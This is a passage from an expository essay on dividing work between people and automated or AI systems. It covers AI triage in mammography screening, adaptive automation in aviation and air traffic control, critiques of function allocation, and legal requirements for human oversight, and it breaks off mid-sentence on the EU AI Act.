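Radiologists' workload fell by 63.6%. Across the trial, the differences amount to about 30 more cancers detected and 220 more recalls, or roughly seven extra recalls for each extra cancer. Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting* reports similar results for both types of exam.

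Clearing an exam cannot detect a cancer, so the extra cancers must have come from the exams that radiologists read with AI support. Routing saved work but did not raise the detection rate. It may even have missed a few cancers, while AI support helped radiologists find more than enough others to make up for them. The detection rates do not count cancers that both strategies missed.

Such cancers may appear later as interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds. The Swedish MASAI trial, which counted interval cancers, randomly assigned women at four sites to standard double reading or to a system in which AI sent low-risk exams to one radiologist and high-risk exams to two. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* gives detection rates of 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 5.0 without, and a 44% lower reading workload with AI. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography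 leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, over two years. The difference was not statistically significant, but there is no sign that reducing the reading workload caused more cancers to be missed.

The MASAI trial supports letting AI decide how many radiologists read an exam. It is weaker evidence for having none read it, because at least one radiologist read every exam in the trial. The trial also covered only one screening round (AJMC, 2026), and the MASAI researchers say that it does not support replacing health professionals.

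Sorting exams by an AI risk score is closer to rejection learning than to learning to defer, because the score doesn't estimate how well a radiologist would read each exam. Researchers may choose the cut-off for practical reasons. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* reviews one simulation in which they set it in advance to clear about half of all exams. The screening results show that a simple version of case routing can work when most cases are normal, but they don't show whether also estimating the radiologist's accuracy would work better.

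### Data, confidence and change

The full deferral rule needs even more data on people's performance than a comparison of averages does. If estimating the nurse's miss rate reliably takes about 40,000 patients, estimating it separately for ten kinds of patient would take about 400,000. Her past decisions may also be a poor guide to how she will act under the new arrangement.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias*, studied 259 clinicians deciding how to treat patients with acute respiratory failure. When the AI withheld its prediction and displayed a message that it was deferring, clinicians left significantly more conditions untreated than they did with no AI at all, even though they had confirmed beforehand that they understood the message did not mean the patient was healthy. A rejector, the component that decides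 when the AI defers, would therefore underestimate how often clinicians miss a condition after a deferral if it were trained on their unaided decisions.

Routing also depends on the model's confidence, which can be high when the model is wrong. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the cancers that the AI missed included four triple-negative tumours, a type that tends to be aggressive. Radiologists found all four by double reading, but three had low AI scores, so a system that cleared low-scoring exams could have missed those three.

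Confidence scores are safer to use if people check what happens to the cases a rule would release. *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) reports such a check for an AI system that answers questions about financial reports. One model writes an answer and another scores it, and the system either releases the answer or sends the question to an expert. Simple rules that released answers after consistently high scores either exceeded a 5% error limit or released at most 1.3% of answers.

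In Cho and Sun's method, experts mark a sample of the answers each candidate rule would release. If an expert marks 59 answers and finds no errors, the true error rate is probably below 5%, because a rule with a 5% error rate would produce such a clean sample less than 5% of the time. Comparing many rules at once requires stronger evidence. Most questions still went to people, but as the experts marked more answers, the share the system could safely release rose from 2.5% to 24.2%, with an error rate of about 1.2%.

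This guarantee holds only while the AI and the mix of cases stay the same. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, researchers ran Google's mammography AI at 12 NHS sites in Britain and had to reset the threshold because the data differed too much from the earlier test data. Sometimes the AI cannot read the cases assigned to it. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, a study at NHS Grampian in Scotland, an IT fault kept the images of 29% of women from reaching the AI. The AI also could not read 10% of the exams it did receive, because they were not types it accepts. A hospital that had cut its staff to match the expected saving would have had too few people to read these cases.

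Routing also changes the work left to people. In AITIC, letting AI clear exams would have raised the cancer rate among the exams left for radiologists from about 7 per 1,000 to about 20 per 1,000. These exams are probably harder on average and take longer to read, so reading time may fall by a smaller percentage than the number of exams. Error rates measured on the usual mix of exams may not apply to them, and radiologists lose the practice they would get from easy cases.

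People's accuracy also varies over a day. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study in which 197 radiologists correctly cleared 82.7% of cancer-free mammograms in the early morning but only 71.7% in the late morning. Their system learns how accuracy changes over a session and uses the person's recent results, so it sends fewer cases to someone who is getting worse. In tests on the recorded answers of three people who had labelled images, it was 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points more accurate than ordinary learning to defer, although the smallest gain could have been due to chance. Their medical test used simulated radiologists with exaggerated fatigue.

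Most of the improvement came from the usual pattern over time. In simulations based on the same three people, withholding all feedback about their recent results lowered performance by at most 0.36 points. A hospital might therefore get much of the benefit from a timetable that sends radiologists fewer cases late in the morning. Feedback is more useful when someone departs from their usual pattern, but the system gets it only from the cases it sends to that person. If it sends a tired radiologist almost no cases, it has little evidence of when she has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest sending her an occasional case to check.

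## The case for adaptive allocation

A system that sends fewer mammograms to a tired radiologist changes the division of work in response to her condition. The engineer William Rouse began arguing for this kind of adaptive allocation in the mid-1970s, while working on a US Air Force project on artificial intelligence in the cockpit. In his later account, which Inagaki quotes, the team first concentrated on getting the technology to work, then found situations in which the pilot and the computer chose reasonable but conflicting actions.

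The Fitts list gives each task permanently to whichever party is better at it. Rouse asked, "Why should function, tasks, etc. be strictly allocated to only one performer?" If a pilot and a computer can both do a task acceptably, it may be better to give it to whichever is free. People's performance also varies. A pilot who is usually better than the computer at checking the fuel system may be worse at it after ten hours of flying, or while dealing with a failed engine.

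The argument applies only to tasks that both the person and the AI can do acceptably. It also assumes that the gain from moving a task is greater than what is lost in the handover.

### The control loop

De Greef and Arciszewski, in *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control*, compare adaptive allocation to an engine controller that supplies less fuel as an aircraft burns its load and gets lighter. Here the quantity that changes is the operator's spare capacity. The system repeats four steps:

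1. It monitors the work or the person, for example by counting unfinished tasks or recording heart rate.
2. It estimates the person's workload from these data.
3. It compares the estimate with an upper and a lower threshold.
4. It moves a task to the machine if the estimate is above the upper threshold, and returns the task if the estimate is below the lower one.

The lower threshold is there because people also perform badly when they have too little to do.

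Chu and Rouse, in *Pilot Decision Making in a Computer-Aided Flight Management Situation*, gave an explicit rule for a pilot who looks after several aircraft subsystems, such as the engines and fuel. If *n*<sub>k</sub> is the number of events waiting in subsystem *k*, and *c*<sub>k</sub> is the cost of making one of them wait, the total is

$$N = \sum_{k} c_k n_k$$

The computer starts helping when *N* rises above *M* and stops when it falls below *m*. Chu and Rouse used a simulation with six subsystems to find values of *M* that would keep the pilot busy about 70% of the time. When the autopilot was flying, *M* was 7 if events were infrequent and 3 if they came twice as often. When the pilot was flying by hand, the values were 3 and 1, so the computer started helping sooner when the pilot had less spare capacity.

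The same rule could help an air traffic controller. Suppose she handles routine transfers, in which she passes an aircraft to the next controller, and conflicts, in which two aircraft are on course to pass too close together. Each waiting transfer adds 1 to *N*, and each waiting conflict adds 3. Software takes over the transfers when *N* is above 5 and returns them when *N* is below 2, but she always handles the conflicts.

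| Time | Transfers waiting | Conflicts waiting | *N* | Who handles transfers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | 2 | 0 | 2 | Controller |
| 10:01 | 3 | 0 | 3 | Controller |
| 10:02 | 4 | 1 | 7 | Software |
| 10:03 | 2 | 1 | 5 | Software |
| 10:04 | 3 | 1 | 6 | Software |
| 10:05 | 1 | 1 | 4 | Software |
| 10:06 | 2 | 0 | 2 | Software |
| 10:07 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Controller |

At 10:02 a storm pushes several flights onto the same route, and new conflicts keep arising until 10:05. The software takes over the transfers so the controller can concentrate on keeping aircraft apart. She gets them back at 10:07, when she has little else to do and handling them will help her keep track of the traffic.

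The gap between the thresholds prevents rapid switching. With a single threshold of 5, responsibility for the transfers would have switched every minute from 10:02 to 10:05, when distracting her would have done the most harm.

### Triggers and how they misfire

Chu and Rouse's rule estimates workload from the number of tasks waiting. Designers have proposed several other triggers, and each can shift a task at the wrong time or fail to shift it.

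A critical event is one that designers have defined in advance as likely to overload people or endanger them. For the controller, it could be the first predicted conflict at 10:02. This trigger is the easiest to build because the software only has to detect the event. However, the same event can overwhelm one controller and barely trouble another, and many small requests can overload a controller without any critical event.

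Critical events can also trigger help for someone who isn't overloaded. In de Greef and Arciszewski's design for warships, the software steps in if the crew has not identified an approaching aircraft before it comes within a set distance. The crew may have plenty of capacity and have missed only this aircraft, so the software takes over that case and leaves the rest of the work to them.

Measuring performance can reveal trouble whatever its cause, but only after the person's work has started to suffer. Researchers often measure it with an artificial second task, which is impractical in a real control room. During real work, they also may not yet be able to tell which decisions are right. De Greef and Arciszewski's software therefore assesses every ship and aircraft independently and compares its assessments with the operator's. A growing number of disagreements may mean the operator is falling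 behind, but it may also mean the software is wrong.

Bodily signals such as heart rate, pupil size and brain activity are most useful when people are watching screens and doing little that a computer could score. But the body reacts after the workload has risen, so a heart-rate trigger might not move the controller's transfers until 10:04, halfway through the busy period. These signals can also rise with effort while performance is still good, so an experienced controller who was working hard but coping well could lose tasks needlessly. Thresholds have to fit the individual, and some operators will object to constant monitoring.

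A predictive model can let a system shift a task before trouble starts. Some models infer what operators intend by comparing their actions with known procedures, while others estimate whether two tasks compete for the same mental resources. But real people may not behave as these models predict. *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle, 2025) presents a method that learns a simplified model of a simulated driver, then searches for a strategy that keeps the car safe whatever the modelled driver does. Any strategy it finds guarantees safety only for drivers who behave like the model.

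Hybrid triggers combine several of these signals. If the software requires both slow responses and a raised heart rate, it will make fewer unnecessary shifts but miss overload that shows up in only one. If either signal is enough, it will miss less overload but make more unnecessary shifts.

### Surprise, confusion and extra work

Even a well-timed change in allocation gives operators something else to keep track of. O'Hara and Higgins (2020), in a review of adaptive automation for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, cite research showing that people often do not notice when the mode has changed. They also warn that performance or a bodily signal may cross a threshold every few seconds, changing the allocation each time. Designers can prevent this by setting a minimum time between changes and by spacing the thresholds apart.

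Inagaki describes two crashes that show how dangerous it can be when the automation does something the crew doesn't intend. Near Strasbourg in the early 1990s, the pilots of an Airbus A320 meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but the autopilot was in a mode that made it descend at 3,300 feet per minute, which was much steeper. At Nagoya in 1994, the pilot of an Airbus A300 accidentally selected the mode for abandoning a landing. He tried to land anyway without cancelling the mode correctly, and the autopilot countered his efforts to descend with stronger commands to climb. The pilots had selected both modes themselves. A system that changes modes by its own rules could cause even more confusion, especially if two situations look alike to the operator but only one meets the condition for a change.

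Operators could tell the system what they plan to do, which would reduce these misunderstandings but add to their workload. The system could instead predict their plans from a model, which would save them work but surprise them whenever the prediction is wrong. Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation*, recommend clear signals of when and why control is passing between the operator and the system.

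### Who may make the switch

The risk of surprise is a good reason to let operators make the changes themselves, as they do in adaptable allocation. They are less likely to be confused by a change they have chosen. They may also have information that the system lacks, for example that a pump will soon be back from maintenance. And if the system sometimes switches tasks wrongly, operators have to monitor the switching on top of their other work. Many designers therefore follow the principle of human-centred automation, under which only the operator may decide when the division changes.

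Rouse made the strongest argument for letting the system decide when to shift tasks between person and software. People need help most when they have the least time to ask for it, and someone with enough spare capacity to instruct and monitor an assistant could probably do the task alone. If the air traffic controller had to request the shift herself at 10:02, she would have to notice that she was overloaded, decide what to give up and tell the software, all while two aircraft were converging on her screen. O'Hara and Higgins report that operators sometimes skip steps like these to save effort.

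Inagaki's mathematical analysis of aborted takeoffs found that authority should sometimes pass from the pilot to the computer within seconds. If an engine fails on the runway, the rule is to stop if the aircraft is below a speed called V1 and to continue otherwise. The crew has only a second or two to recognise the failure, decide and start to brake. His model allows for false alarms, misunderstandings and hesitation, and compares the expected losses when the pilot decides and when the computer does. The pilot should decide when the aircraft is far below V1. If the aircraft is very close to V1 and the pilot might hesitate, the computer should decide, because there is no time for delay. Between these speeds, the answer depends on the situation.

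Chu and Rouse compromise by letting the computer start a change and the pilot refuse it. A symbol flashes for four seconds before the computer takes over a subsystem. The pilot can claim the subsystem during that time or override the computer later. Refusing takes less work than asking for help, although a busy pilot may miss the symbol. O'Hara and Higgins describe another compromise, in which either the person or the computer can start the change. They cite Inagaki and Sheridan's suggestion that people can accept a machine that does what they have failed to do, but may resist one that stops them from doing what they want. Laboratory experiments have favoured each side of the dispute under different conditions.

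### Ground collision avoidance

Adaptable allocation fails when the operator cannot act. Fighter pilots can lose consciousness in tight turns, which drain blood from the brain. They can also become disoriented, or concentrate so hard on a target that they fly into the ground. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, such crashes of undamaged aircraft accounted for 26% of US Air Force aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

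The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has protected US F-16s since 2014. It uses the aircraft's position, its performance limits and a digital map of the terrain to predict whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground. If so, the system waits until the last moment, then rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. The pilot does not have to do anything but can override the system. In one training flight, a student pilot passed out during a high-speed manoeuvre. The system began the recovery, and he woke up in time to pull up harder himself.

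Lockheed Martin credits the automatic ground collision avoidance system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved, and estimates that the system can prevent 98% of deaths from this kind of crash. Both organisations helped to develop the system, but there is little doubt about cases such as the two that Popular Science describes, in which F-16 pilots passed out over Nevada about six months apart and the system recovered both aircraft.

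The US Navy's Super Hornets already had a system that warned pilots about terrain, but a warning cannot help an unconscious pilot. In its budget request for 2026, the Navy said that automatic recovery could have prevented several fatal crashes over the past two decades (quoted in The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers*, 2025). *Test Squadrons Prove ATAWS Ready for Legacy Hornet Fleet* (Briggs, 2026) reports that the Navy has since tested automatic recovery on older Hornets. The Navy will begin fitting it to Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week. In December 2026, the news site NEWSru.co.il reported that Israel would soon add Auto GCAS to its F-16s.

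Auto GCAS is strong evidence for letting a machine take control in one kind of emergency, but much weaker evidence for shifting ordinary tasks as workload changes. Its trigger depends on the aircraft's path and the terrain, so it doesn't have to estimate the pilot's mental state. By the time it acts, a pilot who was aware of the danger would normally have pulled up already. Pilots also almost always want to avoid hitting the ground, which is what the system is designed to prevent. The air traffic controller, by contrast, might have good reasons to keep her transfers at 10:02.

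### Use in aviation and nuclear plants

Systems that respond to the operator's state are still mostly a research goal in aviation. Vogl and colleagues found that pilots usually select automated functions by hand. Bernabei and Costantino (2024), who reviewed 181 documents on adaptive automation, describe it as established in aviation and the car industry but still rare in manufacturing. The two reviews seem to conflict partly because Bernabei and Costantino also count systems that the operator switches.

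O'Hara and Higgins found only a few examples in the nuclear industry. General Electric's Advanced Boiling Water Reactor lets operators run normal operations manually, follow the computer's guidance, or have the computer carry out the steps. Électricité de France built a prototype control room in which operators could choose how much of each procedure to automate, but no one published a test of how well it worked. In 2016, NuScale, which designs small reactors, planned to divide startup into automated sequences, with operators checking the result of each before starting the next.

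O'Hara and Higgins concluded that operators command the changes in all these systems, and that plants were unlikely to adopt other triggers soon. However, their descriptions include some automatic changes. After a reactor shuts down unexpectedly, NuScale's design silences that reactor's alarms and rearranges the main display to show the most relevant information. General Electric's system returns to manual operation when it detects an abnormal condition, such as an emergency shutdown. General Electric's approach is the opposite of what Rouse proposed, because it returns work to operators just as their workload is likely to rise.

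## The case against dividing work task by task

Fixed, adaptive and adaptable allocation all assume that a task stays the same whether a person or a machine does it. Some researchers reject this assumption. They argue that automating one task changes the others, so a list of who does what goes out of date as soon as staff start using the machine. In their view, designers should focus on how people and machines work together.

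### Jordan's objection to comparison

Nehemiah Jordan made an early version of this argument in 1963. He accepted that the Fitts list's facts about the abilities of people and machines "are all correct" (quoted in de Winter and Dodou). But he objected to using them to compare people with machines, because designers then have to describe people in terms that suit machines, such as speed and accuracy. Engineers can generally build a machine to perform any function that someone can describe exactly, as Fitts also came to recognise. Designers who rely on the comparison therefore end up trying to "design the man out of the system".

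Jordan proposed instead treating people and machines as complementary. He wrote that people are flexible and machines are consistent, so each can supply what the other lacks. On the hospital ward, software could check every patient's readings in the same way all night, while the nurse dealt with patients who didn't fit the usual pattern. The hospital would judge the two by how many cases of sepsis they caught together.

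De Winter and Dodou reply that the Fitts list assigned to people the abilities that nobody could describe mechanically, such as inductive reasoning. This reply is weaker now than it would have been in 1951, because machines can now reason inductively. But Jordan's contrast is weaker too, because language models are flexible and often inconsistent. His argument also doesn't show that replacing people is a mistake, since a hospital might have good reason to use a machine that did the whole job better. The harder case is a job that engineers can automate only in part.

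### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge examined what happens to the people who remain after work is automated. She defined an irony as a combination of circumstances that produces the direct opposite of what people might expect. Her examples come mainly from industrial plants and cockpits.

Designers often automate because they consider operators unreliable, but designers' own mistakes can be a major source of operating problems. Designers who try to eliminate the operator still leave the operator with every task they cannot work out how to automate. These tasks may be an arbitrary collection, and the operator may have little support for doing them.

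One of the tasks left to people is taking over when the automation fails. Experienced operators can bring a process smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while beginners overshoot and make it swing around the target. Because physical skills decline without use, an expert who has spent years watching a machine may control the process like a beginner. Yet a takeover usually happens when something has gone wrong, which is when the operator needs more skill and a lighter workload than average.

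Operators also need to understand the plant and know its current state. Bainbridge argued that people develop this understanding by controlling the process and seeing the results, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. Manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking control to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator who has to take over suddenly has no time to do this.

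Monitoring the automation is harder than it looks. Experiments have shown that even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour. Engineers can add an alarm, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking in what they mean. The automation may also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to control.

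Bainbridge considered another irony more serious. Designers install a computer because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is working. If the computer decides faster and considers more factors, the operator can't check each decision in time and can judge only whether the results seem acceptable. And if designers automated the decision because human judgment was inadequate, it is unclear why the operator's judgment should prevail when the two disagree. Bainbridge called monitoring such a computer "an impossible task". Designers could make the computer decide by methods and at a speed that people can follow, but this might lose some of the efficiency that justified automation.

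"Impossible" is too strong for some kinds of checking. Software may class a patient as healthy when a nurse can see that the patient is grey and confused, signs that the recorded readings don't show. Bainbridge's argument applies best when the operator and the computer have the same data.

Plants train operators to follow procedures, but keep them there to improvise when the procedures don't cover the situation. Operators who deal with frequent alarms get practice on the job, while those who run a very reliable system get almost none. The most successful automation may therefore require the most spending on training.

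Bainbridge's remedies still involve deciding who does what. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the plant should do it automatically. If a failure develops within seconds, the response must be automatic and reliable. If engineers can't achieve that and a failure would be unacceptable, they shouldn't build the plant. Operators could control the process by hand for a short time each shift or practise on a simulator. Automatic systems should fail obviously, so that people notice. She thought that assigning tasks by ability was "no longer sufficient", because it overlooked how people and computers work together and how operators keep their skills and motivation. Her argument supports adding these considerations to the comparison of people and computers, and a designer could accept it and still allocate functions.

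### Work that automation creates

Sidney Dekker and David Woods, who study safety and human factors, wanted designers to stop comparing what people and machines each do better. In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (2002), they argued that automation transforms people's work and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. Critics use the term "substitution myth" for the idea that a machine can take over one part of a job and leave the rest unchanged. Dekker and Woods proposed that designers ask a different question about people and machines: "How do we make them get along together?"

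New technology can create new work, as it did in heart surgery. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) describes a 1996 study of anaesthetic teams with new equipment for monitoring patients on a heart-lung machine. To follow rapid changes in blood pressure, the teams had to prepare the equipment before every operation. Technicians plugged in the sensor cables, labelled each channel and set the sensors to zero. They then chose which channels would appear in a window with a fixed scale and opened that window, which staff came to call the "normal" screen.

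A designer who listed the team's functions beforehand might have assigned "display blood pressure" to the machine and missed the set-up work. But the hospital could have discovered this work in a trial and perhaps automated it by saving the settings. The example is strong evidence that technology creates new tasks, but weaker evidence that designers can't allocate them.

Much depends on how many of these tasks designers can find in advance. Hollnagel and Dekker argue that work as people do it will always differ from work as designers imagine it, and that systems function mostly because people adapt to make up the difference. If so, besides running a trial before installation, a hospital would have to watch how staff actually work after each change and leave them room to adapt.

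Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”*, apply the same reasoning to robots and military systems. They argue that automating part of a task makes people and machines depend on each other in new ways. They also support a US Defense Science Board task force's advice that the Department of Defense stop debating levels of autonomy, partly because one level cannot describe a mission in which work is divided differently for each function.

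According to Bradshaw and colleagues, a single scale also confuses how well a machine can manage without help with how freely people let it act. NASA's early Mars rovers could do more by themselves than NASA allowed. A large team of engineers directed them in detail because failure would have been so costly.

### Observable, predictable and directable machines

If designers are to plan for people and machines working together, they need to know what to build. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, offer three requirements:

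- **Observable:** others can see the relevant parts of the machine's state and what it knows about the task and its surroundings.
- **Predictable:** others can rely on what the machine will do when they plan their own actions.
- **Directable:** others can influence what the machine does, through commands, suggestions or warnings.

The requirements also apply to the person, because the machine may need to observe, predict and direct what the person does. Designers should aim to meet each requirement well enough rather than as fully as possible, since too much information can be as harmful as too little.

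The two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX show what can happen when a machine does not meet these requirements. Hollnagel and Dekker describe how software put the aircraft into a dive. Boeing had insisted that pilots moving from earlier 737s needed no extra training. Neither the pilots nor the airlines knew that the software existed, so the pilots could not predict what it would do.

Johnson and colleagues illustrate the requirements with a robot that can steer around obstacles but sometimes misjudges whether it can drive through one. A person can help, but she has to see the obstacle, so the design must make it observable. Her answer has to change the robot's route, so the robot must be directable. She must also be able to rely on the robot to ask before it proceeds, so it must be predictable. In the original system, the robot sent a picture and a yes-or-no question to a handheld device.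 If nobody answered in time, it decided for itself.

### Mapping who depends on whom

For larger tasks, Johnson and colleagues use an interdependence analysis. Designers break the task into steps and list the knowledge, skills and other abilities each step requires. They rate how well one party could perform each step and how much the other could help, then repeat the ratings with the roles reversed. Help may be essential, or it may only make the work faster or more reliable.

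Johnson and colleagues used this method in a 2013 robotics contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Each team remotely controlled a simulated humanoid robot. In one task the robot had to pick up a hose, attach it to a spigot and turn a valve. The table summarises part of their analysis of picking up the hose.

| Step | Robot | Human operator | What the design needs |
|---|---|---|---|
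| Keep its balance while walking | Has to do this alone | Can't help much, because signals take at least half a second | Very reliable walking software |
| Recognise the hose | Can't | Can, from the video | A way for the operator to mark the hose's position for the robot |
| Position the hand | Can, but not reliably | Can, but not reliably | A preview of the arm's movement that the operator can correct |
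| Check the grip | Can't | Can, with a good view | A view from any angle, and a chance to check before the robot continues |

The last row helped explain why the team had repeatedly failed to automate the grasp by replaying a recording of a successful attempt. The robot couldn't check its own grip, and the replay gave the operator no chance to check it. The team then had the robot replay the recording one step at a time. The operator could now see a mistake but not correct it, so each failure meant recording the sequence again.

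In the final version, the operator could change, repeat or skip any step. The team used 50 recorded sequences across its five attempts at the hose task, and half of the sequences ran without intervention. Eight failed, but the team recovered from each failure.

The team won the contest with 52 points out of 60, and the runner-up scored 39. DARPA had limited how much data teams could send, to encourage more independent robots. The winners accepted a penalty for using more data so that the operator could stay involved. Their result shows that close cooperation can beat an emphasis on independence, at least with the robots of 2013. It is less clear how much the method contributed, because the 26 teams also differed in software and skill.

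### Designers still have to choose

De Winter and Dodou object that designers can't use theories of complementarity to decide whether to automate a particular function. A hospital that buys sepsis software has to decide whether the software may order drugs, and it can't settle this by asking how the nurse and the software can work together. De Winter and Dodou also report a reply from the researcher Gavan Lintern that nobody who wants to work with engineers can seriously abandon function allocation. Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, agrees that dividing roles is critical to design but finds that researchers have made little progress on it in more than 60 years, which Dekker and Woods could cite in their own favour.

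Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, who developed the four-stage model of automation, replied in 2008 that Dekker and Woods had misdescribed their approach. They also defended the concepts of workload and situation awareness against the charge that they were folk psychology, arguing that researchers can measure and test them.

De Winter and Dodou make a similar complaint about the critics' own theories, which they say are hard to compare with data or prove wrong. This objection is fair against a general call for teamwork, but less convincing against interdependence analysis, which led Johnson's team to definite choices. The team worked hard on walking because the operator couldn't help with balance, and it wrote no software to recognise the hose because it expected the operator to remain more reliable. Researchers could test the method by giving similar teams the same robot and assigning some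 to use interdependence analysis and others a simple comparison of abilities.

Those choices also depended on comparing people with machines, much as the Fitts list does. Interdependence analysis adds a comparison of how much each could help the other. As machines improve, its ratings will go out of date too.

The cognitive engineer Emilie Roth and her colleagues published a method in 2019 that openly combines both approaches. Kovesdi (2023), in *A Review of Sociotechnical Approaches for Nuclear Power Plant Modernization*, describes four parts:

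1. Analyse what the work demands, including its goals and constraints.
2. Explore different ways to distribute the work between people and automation.
3. Examine how people and automation would depend on each other under each arrangement.
4. Weigh the advantages and disadvantages of the alternatives.

The second part still involves deciding who does what, but separately for each situation. A hospital could make a table with a column for each function and a row for each situation, such as a normal day, a short-staffed night and a software failure. Software might screen patients in the first two situations and nurses in the third. The next part would then show that nurses who screen only during failures need practice that the normal arrangement doesn't give them. The hospital might therefore have nurses screen some patients every week, even if the software usually does it better.

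Kovesdi plans to use these methods to modernise US nuclear plants, which need to cut costs to compete with other sources of electricity. Engineers have already used one of the tools, a diagram of the information and decisions involved in a task, for a major safety-related upgrade at a US plant. It helped them set standards for testing the actions operators still perform by hand. Kovesdi also recommends testing different allocations in a simulator and measuring workload, situation awareness, performance and teamwork. Such trials would help answer the complaint that the critics' ideas are untestable, but he reports no results comparing this approach with a simpler one.

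### High automation with high human control

The ten-level scale of automation implies that people lose control as machines do more. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman rejected this trade-off in 2020 and proposed treating automation and human control as separate dimensions. A bicycle has little automation and gives its rider a lot of control, while an airbag is highly automated and gives the passenger almost none. A digital camera can have a lot of both, because it sets the focus and exposure while the photographer chooses the subject and the moment and can change the settings.

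The camera shows that automating some functions can give a person more control over the result. But the photographer and the camera mostly control different things, so the example is also a successful division of tasks. High automation and high human control are harder to combine in a single decision, especially a fast one. For example, a physician who has ten seconds to veto a drug order formally has control but may not have time to use it.

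Shneiderman also disagrees with researchers who want machines to be teammates. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, reports Shneiderman's concern that this idea could weaken human oversight and control. Xu accepts collaboration between people and AI as long as people lead and keep final authority. Johnson and colleagues describe a more equal relationship, in which a machine may also direct a person, but in their contest the operator could correct the robot's actions or choose another approach.

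## Reserving judgments for people, and removing people altogether

Xu's condition that people keep final authority does not depend on who makes fewer mistakes. Many lawyers, philosophers and officials likewise believe that some judgments belong to people even when a machine is more accurate. Supporters of full automation, however, believe that once a machine is more accurate, requiring a person to approve its decisions makes the results worse and gives the public false reassurance.

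### Why accuracy might not be enough

One reason to reserve a judgment for people is that someone must answer for it. Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that nobody can fully predict what a learning machine will do, so it may be unfair to blame its makers or users for the harm it causes. Robert Sparrow applied this argument in *Killer Robots* (2007) to weapons that choose their own targets. If such a weapon kills civilians, the programmers may have warned of the risk, the commanding officer did not pick the target, and punishing a machine makes no sense. He thought war is justifiable only if someone can answer for the deaths, so he concluded that using these weapons would be unethical.

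The gap is narrower than this suggests. An officer who sends out a weapon knowing that it misidentifies one target in a hundred has chosen to take that risk and can be held responsible for it. The gap is then limited to failures that nobody could reasonably have expected, and people often escape blame for those even when no machine is involved. A legislature can also make a company pay for harm without proof of fault, though this compensates victims without blaming anyone.

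Another reason to reserve judgments for people is that institutions owe people an explanation of decisions that affect them and a chance to appeal. Houston's school district used secret software to score teachers by their pupils' test results, and could dismiss teachers who scored badly. The teachers had no way to check the calculations, so even if the scores had been right on average, a teacher with a wrong score could not have shown that it was wrong. The district would not promptly correct a mistake in one teacher's score, partly because rerunning the analysis could change everyone else's. In 2017 a federal judge let the teachers' claim of unfair procedure go to trial, and the district settled.

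But a decision can come with reasons and an appeal even if a person didn't make it. A published formula may explain a decision better than a head teacher who relies on instinct and finds reasons afterwards. The Houston case supports disclosure and an independent appeal more than it supports having a person score every teacher.

The third reason concerns who has the authority to decide which harms are acceptable. In the sepsis example, the choice between the nurse and the software depended on how much worse a missed case was than a false alarm. Nobody can work that out from accuracy figures, and patients may object if a software supplier decides it for them.

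Kidney transplants are the best example, because a more accurate forecast of survival would not settle how much survival should count in deciding who gets a kidney. *Voices in the Code* (Robinson, 2022) recounts how the United States rewrote its rules for allocating donated kidneys. An early proposal would have ranked patients partly by the extra years of life each could expect from a transplant. Many people objected because this would have moved kidneys from older patients to younger ones. The final rules, which followed about ten years of public argument, offered the best fifth of kidneys first to the patients with the longest survival predicted by a formula. For the other kidneys, they gave more weight to time spent waiting.

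Software now does most of the ranking of patients for each kidney, but people still choose the rule it follows. The authority argument therefore requires a person to decide each case only when nobody can write the rule in advance. For example, the laws of war forbid attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, and there is no agreed formula for "excessive".

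### What EU law requires

Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has given people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way, as when a lender refuses credit. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. These exceptions are narrower for sensitive data such as health records.

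A bank might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve every automated refusal. European privacy regulators say in their guidance that token approval isn't enough and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The German credit-scoring company SCHUFA argued that the rule didn't apply to it because it only supplied a score and lenders made the decisions. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

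Article 14 of the EU AI Act concerns the design of "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, lending, policing and medicine. Their makers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

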